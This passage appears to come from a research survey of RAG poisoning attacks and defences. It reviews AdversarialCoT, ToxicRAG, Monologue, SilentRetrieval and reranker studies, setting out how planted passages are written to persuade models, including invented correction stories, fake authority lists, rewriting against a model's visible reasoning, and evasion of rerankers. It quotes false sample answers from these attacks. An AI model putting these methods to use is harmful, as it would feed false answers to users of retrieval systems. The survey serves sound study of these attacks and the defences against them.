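Some models compare the retrieved passages in a long chain of thought before they answer, which might be expected to help them notice a passage that disagrees with the rest. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses that chain of thought as a source of information for the attacker. Its planted passage reads like the model's own reasoning, with an opening, a review of the evidence, and the false answer as its conclusion.

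An attacking model, Kimi K2, first observes how the target reasons about a few questions and drafts a passage in a similar form. The attacker plants the draft, asks the question and reads the reply. If the retriever missed the passage, the attacking model makes it more relevant. If the target read the passage and rejected it, the attacking model looks in the chain of thought for the evidence behind the rejection and rewrites the passage to counter it. The process repeats for up to three rounds.

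AdversarialCoT uses one passage per question but needs far more access than DenialRAG. The attacker must see the target's reasoning and the list of retrieved documents, and must be able to replace the planted text on the live system several times. If a product hid its reasoning, the attacker would lack the information that guides the rewriting.

The researchers tested 100 questions from each of the three usual datasets, with Co-Condenser as the retriever and k = 5, and checked every result by hand. The table gives success rates for the draft and the revised passage.

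| Target model | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% → 67% | 28% → 66% | 39% → 75% |
| Qwen3 | 40% → 71% | 34% → 74% | 47% → 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 29% → 59% | 21% → 52% | 39% → 71% |

Revision raised the retrieval rate from 73–91% to 90–99% and the conditional success rate from 23–55% to 54–83%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the document more persuasive to the model rather than more often retrieved.

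Song and colleagues tested whether reasoning protects a model by comparing two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, a standard one and one that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The table gives success rates, and MS MARCO is the main dataset for these comparisons.

| Attack, one passage | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence stating the false answer | 32% | 24% |
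| Command to give the false answer | 34% | 25% |
| Command that also dismisses the other passages | 65% | 32% |
| PoisonedRAG | 58% | 51% |
| AdversarialCoT, draft | 53% | 56% |
| AdversarialCoT, revised | 72% | 74% |

Reasoning halved the success rate of the strongest command. It made no difference to AdversarialCoT and little to PoisonedRAG, whose 7-point drop is within the sampling error for 100 questions. A model that reasons about its sources can detect that a command is out of place, but it has no obvious way to detect a false statement unless it learned the answer in training. The comparison covers one pair of small models, which may differ in other ways besides reasoning.

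The larger commercial models don't show a clear benefit from reasoning either. GPT-5-mini reasons before it answers, but in Korn's test at the default medium effort, one CorruptRAG passage misled it on 83% of questions. In DenialRAG's experiments, prompt injection succeeded as often against GPT-5-mini as against GPT-4o-mini. That contradicts the result for commands on the Qwen models, unless substring matching counted many refusals as successes. None of these studies tested the effect of reasoning directly by varying its amount within a single model.

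Most of AdversarialCoT's 23-point lead over PoisonedRAG on the reasoning model comes from revising its passage over several rounds, while PoisonedRAG's passage was written once. The revised passage succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 51% for PoisonedRAG. The unrevised draft beat PoisonedRAG by only 5 points on that model and lost to it by 5 on the standard model. The draft was retrieved less often, reaching the top five for 74% of questions, compared with 99% for PoisonedRAG. When it was retrieved, it succeeded 76% of the time with the reasoning model, compared with 52% for PoisonedRAG. The AdversarialCoT paper doesn't include CorruptRAG or AuthChain, which would have been harder to beat.

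Passages tuned against one model usually lost much of their effect on others. Song and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 in 18 combinations of source model, target model and dataset. The success rate fell in 15 combinations, usually by 30% or more, and rose in three, all with Qwen3 as the new target. An attacker who doesn't know which model a system runs can't rely on the success rates in the first table.

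### How recent the tested models are

GPT-5.5 is the newest OpenAI model in these one-passage tests, and it was tested on 300 questions without a defence and scored by substring matching. The reasoning models that Song and colleagues tested all date from 2025. Few of the tests include Claude or Gemini models. *Poisoned Playbooks* tests Claude Opus 4.6 and a Gemini model, but on security challenges, and its results can't be converted into a success rate for ordinary questions.

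Jung and colleagues report the only results for a Claude model in the usual kind of experiment. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and used a judge model for scoring. Their own attack plants ten passages per question, but they ran CorruptRAG and prompt injection with only one. Every test included some defence. Reranking, in which a second model reorders the retrieved passages, is probably the closest to an undefended system, because a passage that copies the question still ranks high.

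| Attack, one passage | Defence | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG | Reranking | 82% | 49% |
| CorruptRAG | Filtering by a language model | 75% | 55% |
| CorruptRAG | Removing passages that contain the question | 6% | 2% |
| Prompt injection | Reranking | 71% | 14% |
| Prompt injection | Removing passages that contain the question | 6% | 2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted both attacks better than the other model did, especially the injected commands. Korn mentions an earlier benchmark that also found Claude-based systems much more resistant than others. But when a reranker was the only defence, one CorruptRAG passage still misled Haiku on about half of the questions. The crudest filter in the table worked best on both models, and it should also catch DenialRAG's passages, because they open with a copy of the question.

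By October 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models were at least one generation newer than any model in these experiments. The results are a poor guide to how the newer models would behave, because an attack's success can change sharply between versions. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the success rate fell by 39 points for prompt injection and 30 for DenialRAG, but only 6 for CorruptRAG.

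## ToxicRAG and Monologue: presenting the false answer as an update

CorruptRAG's planted passage calls the correct answer outdated but gives no reason why it changed. ToxicRAG and Zhao and colleagues' Monologue, two attacks developed independently and published in autumn 2026, supply one. In both, the attacker concedes that the correct answer used to be accepted, then invents an event or a corrected record that replaced it.

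### From 23 episodes to 24

One of Monologue's target questions is also DenialRAG's example: how many episodes are in the fourth season of *Chicago Fire*? The correct answer is 23, and the target answer is 24. DenialRAG's passage calls 23 a counting mistake. Monologue's passage first gives 23 as the original listing, backed by studio records, then says that later studio records confirm 24. The retriever ranked Monologue's passage first, and Llama 3.1 8B replied that the season was initially listed with 23 episodes but that later records confirm 24.

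A clean passage that gives 23 no longer contradicts the planted one, because the generator can treat it as an older record. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models resist a direct contradiction but tend to accept a coherent account of how an official answer changed. The account doesn't have to be possible, since this one dates the original confirmation to January 2013, when the series was still in its first season.

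Some facts can change, such as a salary or the holder of an office. For facts that can't, the attacker has to invent a correction to the record. One example in *ToxicRAG* is about who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise, but the passage claims that newly found studio contracts exposed a labelling error and that Hugh Grant played the role. The attacker concedes only that people used to believe the correct answer, which is similar to DenialRAG's explanation of a supposed mistake.

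### ToxicRAG: a cause and a list of authorities

ToxicRAG uses a DeepSeek language model to write the passage. The model first invents a short chain of events, such as a discovery or policy change, to explain why the old answer no longer holds. It then lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer, 15 by default, and combines everything into a paragraph of at most 220 words. ToxicRAG presents a consensus that formed after the invented events, whereas AuthChain attaches one endorsement to a self-contained set of facts.

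The same model then checks the passage by answering the question from it alone. If the answer doesn't contain the target answer, the model revises the passage, up to twice by default. The attacker never queries the target system. Unlike PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, the method doesn't copy the question into the passage, so retrieval depends on the passage being about the same subject as the question.

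The target answers can be absurd. In one published example, a passage about breakthroughs in "bio-kinetic research" led the system to reply that a wrist sprain gives a person the ability to fly. The researchers picked these examples by hand and didn't keep the full records, so the examples illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how often it works.

The main experiment limited every method to one passage per question. The table shows the range of attack success rates across four small open-weight generators, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen.

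| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

ToxicRAG had the highest rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset and tied with the rewritten CorruptRAG in the other. Its lead over the next-best attack was 5 to 9 points on Natural Questions, 7 to 11 on HotpotQA and at most 4 on MS MARCO.

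Those leads are uncertain because the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. The researchers' own figures for ToxicRAG also disagree. In the main experiment, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions targets with Llama 3 8B. In a later comparison of retrievers, which lists the same generator, default retriever and top-k, it succeeded on 71%. On HotpotQA, the figure fell from 80% to 70%. AuthChain reached 83% on Natural Questions with that generator, so the lower figure would put ToxicRAG 12 points behind instead of 5 points ahead.

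### What the small collections hide

The experiment searched only a sample of each dataset. For Natural Questions, the collection held 115 to 127 clean passages and the 100 planted ones, instead of the full 2.7 million. The paper's retrieval measure counts any planted passage as a hit, including one written for another question. ToxicRAG scores 100% on this dataset, but five passages drawn at random from such a collection would include a planted one about 95% of the time. The score is therefore almost no evidence of whether the right passage reached the generator.

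The small collection also contains only slightly more than one clean passage per target question, so the planted passage seldom has to compete with several sources that repeat the correct answer. When the researchers enlarged the HotpotQA collection in steps up to 100,000 passages, ToxicRAG's success varied less than that of CorruptRAG's template, but even the largest collection was only about 2% of the full dataset.

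MS MARCO, with 9,139 clean passages, is the most informative of the three datasets. At least one planted passage reached the top five for 66% of questions under ToxicRAG, compared with 83% under the rewritten CorruptRAG. ToxicRAG succeeded on 61 to 63% of questions, so its passage must have worked more than 90% of the time once it reached the prompt, while CorruptRAG's worked about 70% of the time. ToxicRAG's weakness on this dataset is retrieval, as expected, since its text doesn't repeat the question. In the retriever comparison, a stronger retriever raised the share of questions with a planted passage in the top five to 79% and the success rate from 56% to 67%.

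The ToxicRAG paper acknowledges that its experiments did not equalise passage length or the number of calls to the attacking model. Length may matter, since some of the shorter limits tested gave lower success than limits of 150 to 250 words. The paper leaves defences to future work.

They also did not test which part of the story makes it persuasive. It made little difference whether they asked for 5 authorities or 25, or allowed no revisions or four, but every version included both authorities and invented events. The passages might work because they give a cause for the change, claim a consensus, deny the old answer, or simply repeat the false one confidently.

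### Monologue: six questions, then one write

Monologue's attacker first sends the target question to the system to see how it answers before the attack. The attacker then uses its own language model to ask five follow-up questions, meant to reveal which sources the system relies on, which details it can't check, and whether it would change its answer if an authoritative record changed.

Zhao and colleagues give a condensed example about how many paintings Vermeer made. The correct answer is 34, and the attacker's target answer is 36. The system cites museum guides and the standard catalogue, and replies that it can't inspect the laboratory studies behind them and that 36 would be right if the catalogue were updated. The attacker's model then writes a story about a correction, using the kinds of sources and gaps that came up in the conversation.

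The attacker does the rest of the preparation offline. A 9-billion-parameter model drafts the passage and also stands in for the generator, answering the question from each draft. If the answer is hedged or returns to the correct fact, the model revises the draft, up to six times at each of four stages. Another small model scores the prose for coherence and readability. The finished passages averaged 40 words and had the target question as their title. The attacker adds the passage to the collection once, then asks the question once more to check whether the attack worked.

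This requires more access than PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, AuthChain, DenialRAG or ToxicRAG, none of which has to converse with the target. Only AdversarialCoT, which rewrites its passage on the live system, needs more. A hundred targets would require 600 preliminary queries, many of them odd questions about where the system gets its facts, which an operator reading the logs might notice.

The conversation may not be worth the extra effort. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack without any preliminary questions, and again with a fixed, generic conversation in place of the real one.

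| Dataset | Six questions | No questions | Generic conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| HotpotQA | 82% | 77% | 81% |
| MS MARCO | 40% | 41% | 47% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and on MS MARCO the real conversation did worst. The researchers accept that they haven't established a benefit from using it. If there is none, an attacker with no access to the target could do about as well, and the attack would need less than its description suggests. The evidence for the offline checks is stronger. Without them, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 82% to 72%, as it lost 15 questions and gained 5 (p = 0.041).

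### Results under defences

The researchers compared Monologue with four older attacks, searching the full collections and scoring with their strict judge model. The table gives success rates, in percent, for the three strongest story-based attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The rewriting defence paraphrases each retrieved passage, not the question. In the last column, the system answers from each passage separately and combines the answers.

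| Dataset | Attack | No defence | InstructRAG | Rewriting | AstuteRAG | Separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Monologue | 82 | 71 | 63 | 30 | 43 |
| | CorruptRAG, rewritten | 65 | 57 | 58 | 35 | 48 |
| | AuthChain | 58 | 59 | 60 | 13 | 41 |
| HotpotQA | Monologue | 82 | 75 | 77 | 46 | 39 |
| | CorruptRAG, rewritten | 49 | 55 | 47 | 29 | 34 |
| | AuthChain | 63 | 68 | 59 | 26 | 32 |
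| MS MARCO | Monologue | 40 | 50 | 39 | 21 | 20 |
| | CorruptRAG, rewritten | 60 | 40 | 49 | 32 | 29 |
| | AuthChain | 33 | 26 | 35 | 12 | 21 |

Without a defence, Monologue's lead on the two Wikipedia datasets is larger than chance would explain. On Natural Questions, Monologue succeeded on 22 questions where CorruptRAG failed and failed on 5 where CorruptRAG succeeded. On HotpotQA, the counts against AuthChain were 27 and 8.

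The order reverses on MS MARCO, where only CorruptRAG succeeded on 33 questions and only Monologue succeeded on 13 (p = 0.0045). Zhao and colleagues suspect that the dataset's keyword-heavy questions favor a passage that repeats the keywords. Such an advantage can hardly come from retrieval, since Monologue's passage reached the top five for 99% of the MS MARCO targets and nearly always ranked first.

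The generator must therefore have rejected the passage more often after reading it. One likely reason is that the clean system already answered far more of the MS MARCO targets correctly, so the planted passage probably competed with better evidence or a better-informed model. PoisonedRAG and AuthChain also did much worse on this dataset, but CorruptRAG, which warns that many sources repeat the old answer, did not. That fits CorruptRAG's resistance to added correct passages, though nobody has tested the explanation here.

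Most of Monologue's successful attacks still worked against rewriting and InstructRAG. AstuteRAG stopped nearly two thirds of them on Natural Questions and almost half on the other two datasets. Under AstuteRAG, CorruptRAG did slightly better than Monologue on Natural Questions and 11 points better on MS MARCO, so a story written to avoid open conflict had no consistent advantage against a defence that looks for conflicts. The paper tested these defences only with an 8-billion-parameter generator. Other researchers have found AstuteRAG and critical-reading prompts much more effective with some larger models.

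### Other retrievers and generators

The pattern stayed mostly the same when the retriever changed. On Natural Questions, Monologue succeeded 82% of the time with Contriever, 79% with BM25 and 63% with BGE-M3, a newer dense retriever. On HotpotQA the figures were 82%, 73% and 82%. Monologue beat the four other attacks in all six cases, but CorruptRAG succeeded most often on MS MARCO with every retriever.

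Changing the generator mattered more. Zhao and colleagues also attacked Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemma 4 12B and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, rebuilding the attack for each. The table averages the success rates over all four generators.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monologue | 67% | 76% | 39% | 60% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 62% | 53% | 53% | 56% |
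| AuthChain | 58% | 69% | 31% | 53% |
| Prompt injection | 45% | 51% | 29% | 41% |
| PoisonedRAG, one passage | 33% | 35% | 12% | 27% |

Monologue had the highest average, but Monologue, CorruptRAG and AuthChain each led in 4 of the 12 combinations of generator and dataset. Much of Monologue's advantage on Natural Questions comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the default generator. With the other three generators, Monologue averaged 61% on that dataset, CorruptRAG 60% and AuthChain 58%. The researchers' claim that Monologue is the strongest attack overall rests on an average lead of about five points, and the size of that lead depends on how many datasets like MS MARCO are included.

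### The same attacks in their own papers and in rival papers

Both new papers reimplemented older attacks for comparison, so the same attack has several published success rates. The table lists these rates for Natural Questions with one planted passage. Each range covers the generators a paper tested, and bold marks a paper's results for its own attack.

| Attack | Zhang and colleagues | *One Shot Dominance* | *ToxicRAG* | Zhao and colleagues |
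|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52–69% | 44–67% | 30–46% | 29–39% |
| CorruptRAG, template | **89–97%** | not tested | 47–58% | not tested |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | **85–95%** | not tested | 73–77% | 42–78% |
| AuthChain | not tested | **74–81%** | 80–83% | 54–63% |
| ToxicRAG | not tested | not tested | **86–91%** | not tested |
| Monologue | not tested | not tested | not tested | **52–82%** |

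The rewritten CorruptRAG succeeded 95% of the time with GPT-4o-mini in its own paper but 65% with Llama 3.1 8B in the Monologue paper. AuthChain's success rate fell from 74–81% to 58% on the same Llama model, and one-passage PoisonedRAG's fell from 52–69% in the CorruptRAG paper to 34%.

The choice of generator may explain the differing results for CorruptRAG, because its original tests used only GPT models and the rival papers used only open-weight ones. But it can't explain the whole pattern. *One Shot Dominance* and Zhao and colleagues both attacked Llama 3 70B, using the same 300 questions and target answers, the full collections, Contriever and k = 5.

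| Attack on Llama 3 70B | Dataset | *One Shot Dominance* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain | Natural Questions | 81% | 54% |
| AuthChain | HotpotQA | 86% | 61% |
| AuthChain | MS MARCO | 85% | 28% |
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 64% | 30% |
| PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA | 60% | 27% |
| PoisonedRAG | MS MARCO | 54% | 13% |

Scoring accounts for part of these gaps, since the AuthChain researchers used substring matching. When Dahal and Xiong rescored one set of replies to PoisonedRAG attacks with a judge model, the attack success rate on Natural Questions fell from 64% to 42%. A similar correction would close about two thirds of the PoisonedRAG gap on that dataset, but would leave more than half of AuthChain's 57-point gap on MS MARCO unexplained.

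The remaining possibility is that the rebuilt AuthChain attacks were weaker than the original. GPT-4 wrote the original passages, but *ToxicRAG* used a DeepSeek model for its version. Zhao and colleagues used small local models for their own attack and don't specify which model wrote their AuthChain passages. They also appear to have given every planted passage the target question as a title, which AuthChain's designers avoided because a pasted question looks unnatural. Weaker writing or an added title could make the passages less convincing, but only a test of the original passages in the new system would show whether it did.

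Stricter scoring doesn't always lower the measured success rate. *ToxicRAG* also used a judge that rejects answers that merely mention the false claim, yet its results for AuthChain on Natural Questions match those in AuthChain's own paper. The tiny collection probably offset the stricter scoring by leaving out most of the competing passages. On MS MARCO, where the sample was larger, AuthChain succeeded 53 to 61% of the time, well below the 74 to 85% in its own paper.

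Designers also put more effort into their own attack. Monologue revises its passages repeatedly, with questions for each target system, while testing only one version of each rival, rebuilt from its published method. All four papers in the table rank their own attack first on average, but in DenialRAG's tests on eight models, CorruptRAG had a higher average than DenialRAG. A paper's figures for its own attack are best read as performance in favourable conditions, and its figures for rivals may be too low.

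Some of the rankings hold when a different laboratory runs the tests. Across the two new papers, AuthChain beat the rewritten CorruptRAG in all eight comparisons on HotpotQA but lost to it in seven of eight on MS MARCO. AuthChain was designed for questions that combine several facts, so its advantage on HotpotQA makes sense. PoisonedRAG trailed both attacks in all 24 combinations of model and dataset.

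Nobody has tested ToxicRAG and Monologue against each other. Their headline figures on Natural Questions, 86–91% and 82%, come from two collections, one more than 10,000 times the size of the other.

### Whether conceding beats denying

Zhao and colleagues argue that saying the correct answer used to be true works better than contradicting it. They tested this on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, using three ways of treating the correct answer, each with and without a correction story.

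| Treatment of the correct answer | No correction story | Correction story |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 55% | 60% |
| Denied | 64% | 73% |
| Conceded | 65% | 82% |

The conceding and denying versions performed equally well without the story. With it, the conceding version scored nine points higher, but that difference is too small to be reliable with 100 questions. About two of the nine points come from retrieval, because the retriever returned the conceding version for 97 questions and the denying version for 94. The comparison used only one generator and one dataset, and did not include MS MARCO, where Monologue performed worst.

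The clearest result in the table is that mentioning the correct answer in either way works better than leaving it out. Zhurekbay and colleagues found much the same when they removed the denial from DenialRAG's passages. In both papers, then, an attacker gains by addressing the correct answer, and the papers differ only on how to do so.

DenialRAG's higher success rate doesn't settle that disagreement. It averaged 86% with Llama 3.1 8B, while Monologue averaged 68% over the same three datasets, but DenialRAG's evaluation scored answers by substring matching and left out questions that the clean system got wrong. Neither paper tested the other's attack.

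CorruptRAG's results count against a general rule that updates work better than blunt contradictions. Zhao and colleagues describe CorruptRAG as a blunt contradiction, yet it beat Monologue on MS MARCO with all three retrievers and three of the four generators. Their description is debatable, because CorruptRAG presents the old answer as both outdated and incorrect, which combines an update with a denial.

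The update story may be most useful against newer models, if they are better at checking a denial than an update, but DenialRAG's tests supported that idea for only some of them. Zhao and colleagues tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, and ToxicRAG tested none larger than 8 billion, so neither paper shows whether the update story helps against the models that are best at recognising a false denial.

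## Rerankers: whether the planted passage stays near the top

In nearly all the experiments so far, the retriever's top five passages went straight to the generator. Many working systems add a reranker between the two, a second model that scores a longer list of candidates against the question and keeps the best few. A planted passage that copies the question gets onto that list almost every time, but the reranker scores it in a different way and may drop it.

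### How a reranker scores a passage

Contriever encodes the question and each passage separately, so the system can calculate millions of passage embeddings before a user asks anything. A reranker is usually a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage as a single text and outputs a relevance score. It can relate each word of the question to each word of the passage, so it can detect whether a passage about a song names a composer. It has to run once for every question-passage pair, which is too slow for a whole collection. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the retriever ranks all N documents, the reranker reorders the top n, and the generator reads the top k of those.

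Contriever ranks a passage that contains only the question "Who wrote the theme song for *Mission: Impossible*?" near the top. A cross-encoder should score that passage below one that credits Schifrin, because it was trained on questions paired with passages that answer them. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* about text that an attacker has optimised to match the question's embedding, because rerankers prefer a passage that reads coherently and contains an answer.

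PoisonedRAG's passage also states an answer, though, and cross-encoders tend to score such passages highly. The score measures relevance, and a false answer can be as relevant as a true one. A reranker should therefore lower the rank of garbled or indirect text much more than that of a short, direct falsehood.

### How far reranking cuts earlier attacks

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests attacks on a system that searches a collection, reranks the results to keep the most relevant, and then answers. Reranking made earlier attacks much less successful. The researchers built a stronger attack that writes a convincing misleading document and makes very small changes to its text so that it passes the reranker and stays readable. This attack outperformed existing ones across several datasets, generators and rerankers.

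According to the paper's lay summary, the attack can remain dangerous with only one planted document. The summary gives no success rate for any number of documents, so it supports the claim that one passage can get past a reranker but doesn't show how often this happens.

Nie and colleagues published attack success rates for two systems, one with only a retriever and one that also split documents into chunks and reranked them. The table shows the range of rates over six generators and three datasets. The Joint-GCG attack optimises a text against the retriever and the generator together, and CRCP is Nie and colleagues' own attack.

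| Attack | Retriever only | Chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

These results probably don't come from planting a single passage. The attacker is allowed to plant "a limited number of documents", and PoisonedRAG's 84 to 93% resembles its original five-passage figures, well above what other researchers measured with one passage. The scoring also seems generous. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the retriever-only system gave the target answer 88% of the time and the correct answer 33% of the time, so at least a fifth of the replies must have been counted as giving both answers.

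The experiment added chunking and reranking at the same time, so the drop can't be credited to the reranker alone. To show what chunking does, the researchers divided the question's similarity to a document's best chunk by its similarity to the whole document. For PoisonedRAG, the median ratio was 0.32 with 128-character chunks and about 0.71 with 512-character chunks. A document that fits inside one chunk scores exactly 1. An ordinary PoisonedRAG passage, made up of a question and about 30 words, is only about 250 characters long, so the documents in this test must have been much longer. Chunking them could separate the copied question from the false claim, but it wouldn't affect a single short passage in the same way.

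The reranker had some effect of its own. CRCP optimises its text against a stand-in reranker and several chunk sizes, so that each chunk contains the claim. Without the part of the method that rewards a high reranker score, CRCP's success rate on Natural Questions with GPT-4o fell from 92% to 56%.

In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) tested reranking without chunking and with one planted passage per question. They retrieved ten passages, reranked them and kept five. Without a reranker, PoisonedRAG succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 55.7% of Natural Questions targets and 46.5% of MS MARCO targets. Two standard rerankers, HLATR and BGE-reranker, left attack success largely unchanged.

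That result would be expected if rerankers give high scores to any passage that answers the question, but the test was also easy for the attacker. The planted passage only had to rank in the top five of ten, so a reranker could move it from first place to fifth and it would still reach the prompt. A shortlist of 50 or 100 would give the reranker more clean passages to rank above it.

Zheng and colleagues then built a reranker that uses the copied question as evidence against a passage. It links every pair of retrieved passages and gives the link between passages i and j the weight

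w = max( sim(i, j) − α × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0 )

Here sim is a similarity score, q is the question, and α sets the size of the penalty for resembling the question. The method then passes scores along the links, much as Google's PageRank did for web pages, and keeps the passages with the highest scores. A passage that closely resembles the question but only loosely resembles the other passages gets weak links and a low score.

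With this penalty, PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-3.5 fell to 3% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on MS MARCO. Without it, when the links were based only on the words passages shared, the rates were 13.5% and 16.5%. The four attacks in the test did not include AuthChain or ToxicRAG, which don't copy the question and so should receive a smaller penalty.

### SilentRetrieval: one fluent passage against optimised text

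*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for a one-passage attack on a system with a reranker. The attack starts from the genuine passage that the retriever ranks first for the target question. A program replaces a few words at a time to keep the passage close to the question, and rejects any version whose perplexity is above 50. Llama 2 then adds a sentence that states the false answer in the passage's own style. Unlike the black-box attacks, this attack requires access to the retriever's internals.

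The main experiment tested attacks on 3,452 Natural Questions queries in a collection of 361,000 passages, with Contriever as the retriever and Llama 2 7B as the generator. Qian also rebuilt four older attacks, limiting each to one passage per question. GPT-4 judged whether each reply endorsed the target answer. The retrieval rate is for the top ten passages.

| Attack | Retrieval rate, top ten | Attack success rate | Perplexity |
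|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning | 72.3% | 38.4% | 847 |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 48.2% | 413 |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 44.1% | 39 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 62.8% | 156 |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 57.5% | 32 |

Clean passages had an average perplexity of 28. On MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, all five attacks did somewhat worse but ranked in the same order. SilentRetrieval succeeded 54.8% of the time and Joint-GCG 58.3%.

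Keeping the planted text fluent lowers the attack's success rate only slightly. Joint-GCG, whose text looks odd, succeeded about five percentage points more often than SilentRetrieval on Natural Questions, although the retriever found its text less often. When Qian tightened SilentRetrieval's perplexity limit from 50 to 30, its success rate fell from 57.5% to 49.2%. Loosening the limit to 80 raised the rate by less than two points.

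The fluent text was much harder to catch. A filter that rejected passages with a perplexity above 50 caught 94% of the corpus-poisoning passages, 79% of PoisonedRAG's, 12% of GASLITE's and 9% of SilentRetrieval's. The filter would also reject nearly 5% of clean passages, because the limit is just above their 95th percentile.

People noticed the difference too. Ten annotators with experience in language research rated 150 passages of each kind and found 83% of the corpus-poisoning passages suspicious, compared with 57% of PoisonedRAG's, 15% of SilentRetrieval's and 7% of the clean ones. The difference between SilentRetrieval's 22 suspicious passages and the 11 clean ones is not significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.064), but the sample is too small to show that readers can't tell the two kinds apart. In a smaller test, three volunteers with experience editing Wikipedia judged that 78% of 50 SilentRetrieval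 passages would survive an initial review, but that test included no genuine passages for comparison.

Qian's version of PoisonedRAG looks like a poor copy of the attack described earlier. Other researchers found one PoisonedRAG passage in the top five for 97 to 99% of Natural Questions targets, whereas Qian's version reached the top ten for 79%. Using GPT-2, Chang and colleagues measured PoisonedRAG's perplexity at 70, while Qian measured 413. Qian may have used the variant that replaces the copied question with optimised words. If so, the comparison shows how fluent passages perform against optimised ones, but not against PoisonedRAG's plain, readable version.

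The success rates may be too high. Corpus poisoning optimises text only for retrieval, and Zhang and colleagues found that it produced the target answer 2% of the time, compared with 38% in Qian's tests. When Qian removed the sentence stating the false answer from SilentRetrieval's passage, the judge still counted 21.3% of the replies as successes. Adding that sentence to the original, unoptimised passage gave only 14.7%, because the retriever returned that passage for only 38% of questions. A passage with the false claim should not do worse than one without it unless many successes have another cause, such as a lenient judge or target answers that the model would give anyway.

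As Qian enlarged the collection from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the retrieval rate fell from 86.4% to 74.2% and the attack's success rate from 59.8% to 41.5%. The success rate fell more, probably because the generator also received better clean passages. Planting three passages per question in the 361,000-passage collection raised the success rate from 57.5% to 69.2%.

### What a reranker did to SilentRetrieval

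Qian then added a small cross-encoder, MiniLM-L6, and separately a hybrid search that combined Contriever with BM25. The generator read five passages, so the table uses the top five. The last column divides the success rate by the retrieval rate, which assumes that every success needed the planted passage.

| System | Retrieval rate, top five | Attack success rate | Success once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
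| Contriever | 76.8% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Contriever and reranker | 62.4% | 46.8% | 75% |
| Hybrid search | 68.1% | 52.3% | 77% |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 54.7% | 41.5% | 76% |

The reranker lowered attack success by about 11 points, almost entirely by keeping the planted passage out of the prompt. When the passage did reach the prompt, the generator followed it about as often as it did without the reranker. Larger rerankers kept the passage out of the top ten somewhat more often. It stayed there for 73% of questions with MiniLM-L6 (22 million parameters) and 68% with MonoT5 (220 million).

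Optimising the text against the same MiniLM-L6 model recovered about four of the lost 11 points, reaching 51.2%, but took 42 minutes per passage instead of 15. Qian didn't test this version against the larger rerankers, which the text would not have been optimised against.

With reranking alone, an attack like this one therefore still succeeds on 40 to 50% of questions. Newer models could behave differently, because the generators date from 2023 and early 2024, and success without a defence ranged from 49% to 57% across the four that Qian tested.

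### First, middle or last in the prompt

A reranker can also leave the planted passage in the prompt but move it down the list. Whether that helps depends on how much attention the generator gives to each position. To measure this, researchers have to place the same passage at different positions while keeping everything else fixed.

When Zhurekbay and colleagues varied the position of DenialRAG's passage, they found no clear difference in success. But the attack succeeded at least 89% of the time at every position, which left little room for a difference to appear. DenialRAG's passage also rejects the correct answer, so it may depend less on coming before the clean passages.

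*MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models a correct text and a competing false one, and changed only their order. The false text misled the models on 3.9% of the questions when it came second and on 38.1% when it came first. Every model did worse when the false text came first. A weaker kind of misleading text almost never worked in either order (0.5% and 1.4%), so coming first helps only a text that is already persuasive.

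*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) likewise found that models rely too heavily on the first piece of evidence, whatever it contains. The researchers compared a model's internal activations when it read several pieces of evidence together with its activations for each piece alone. At every layer, the activations for the combined evidence were consistently closer to those for the first piece. This suggests that the bias arises while the model reads the evidence, before it starts writing its answer.

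Other experiments also find an advantage for the last position. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) placed hard distractors, which are passages that look relevant but mislead, at different positions in the prompt. Their distracting effect was 36 to 44% at the beginning or end and 28 to 34% in the middle. These percentages aren't attack success rates, because the passages weren't written by an attacker to promote a particular answer, but an attacker's passage probably benefits from the same positions.

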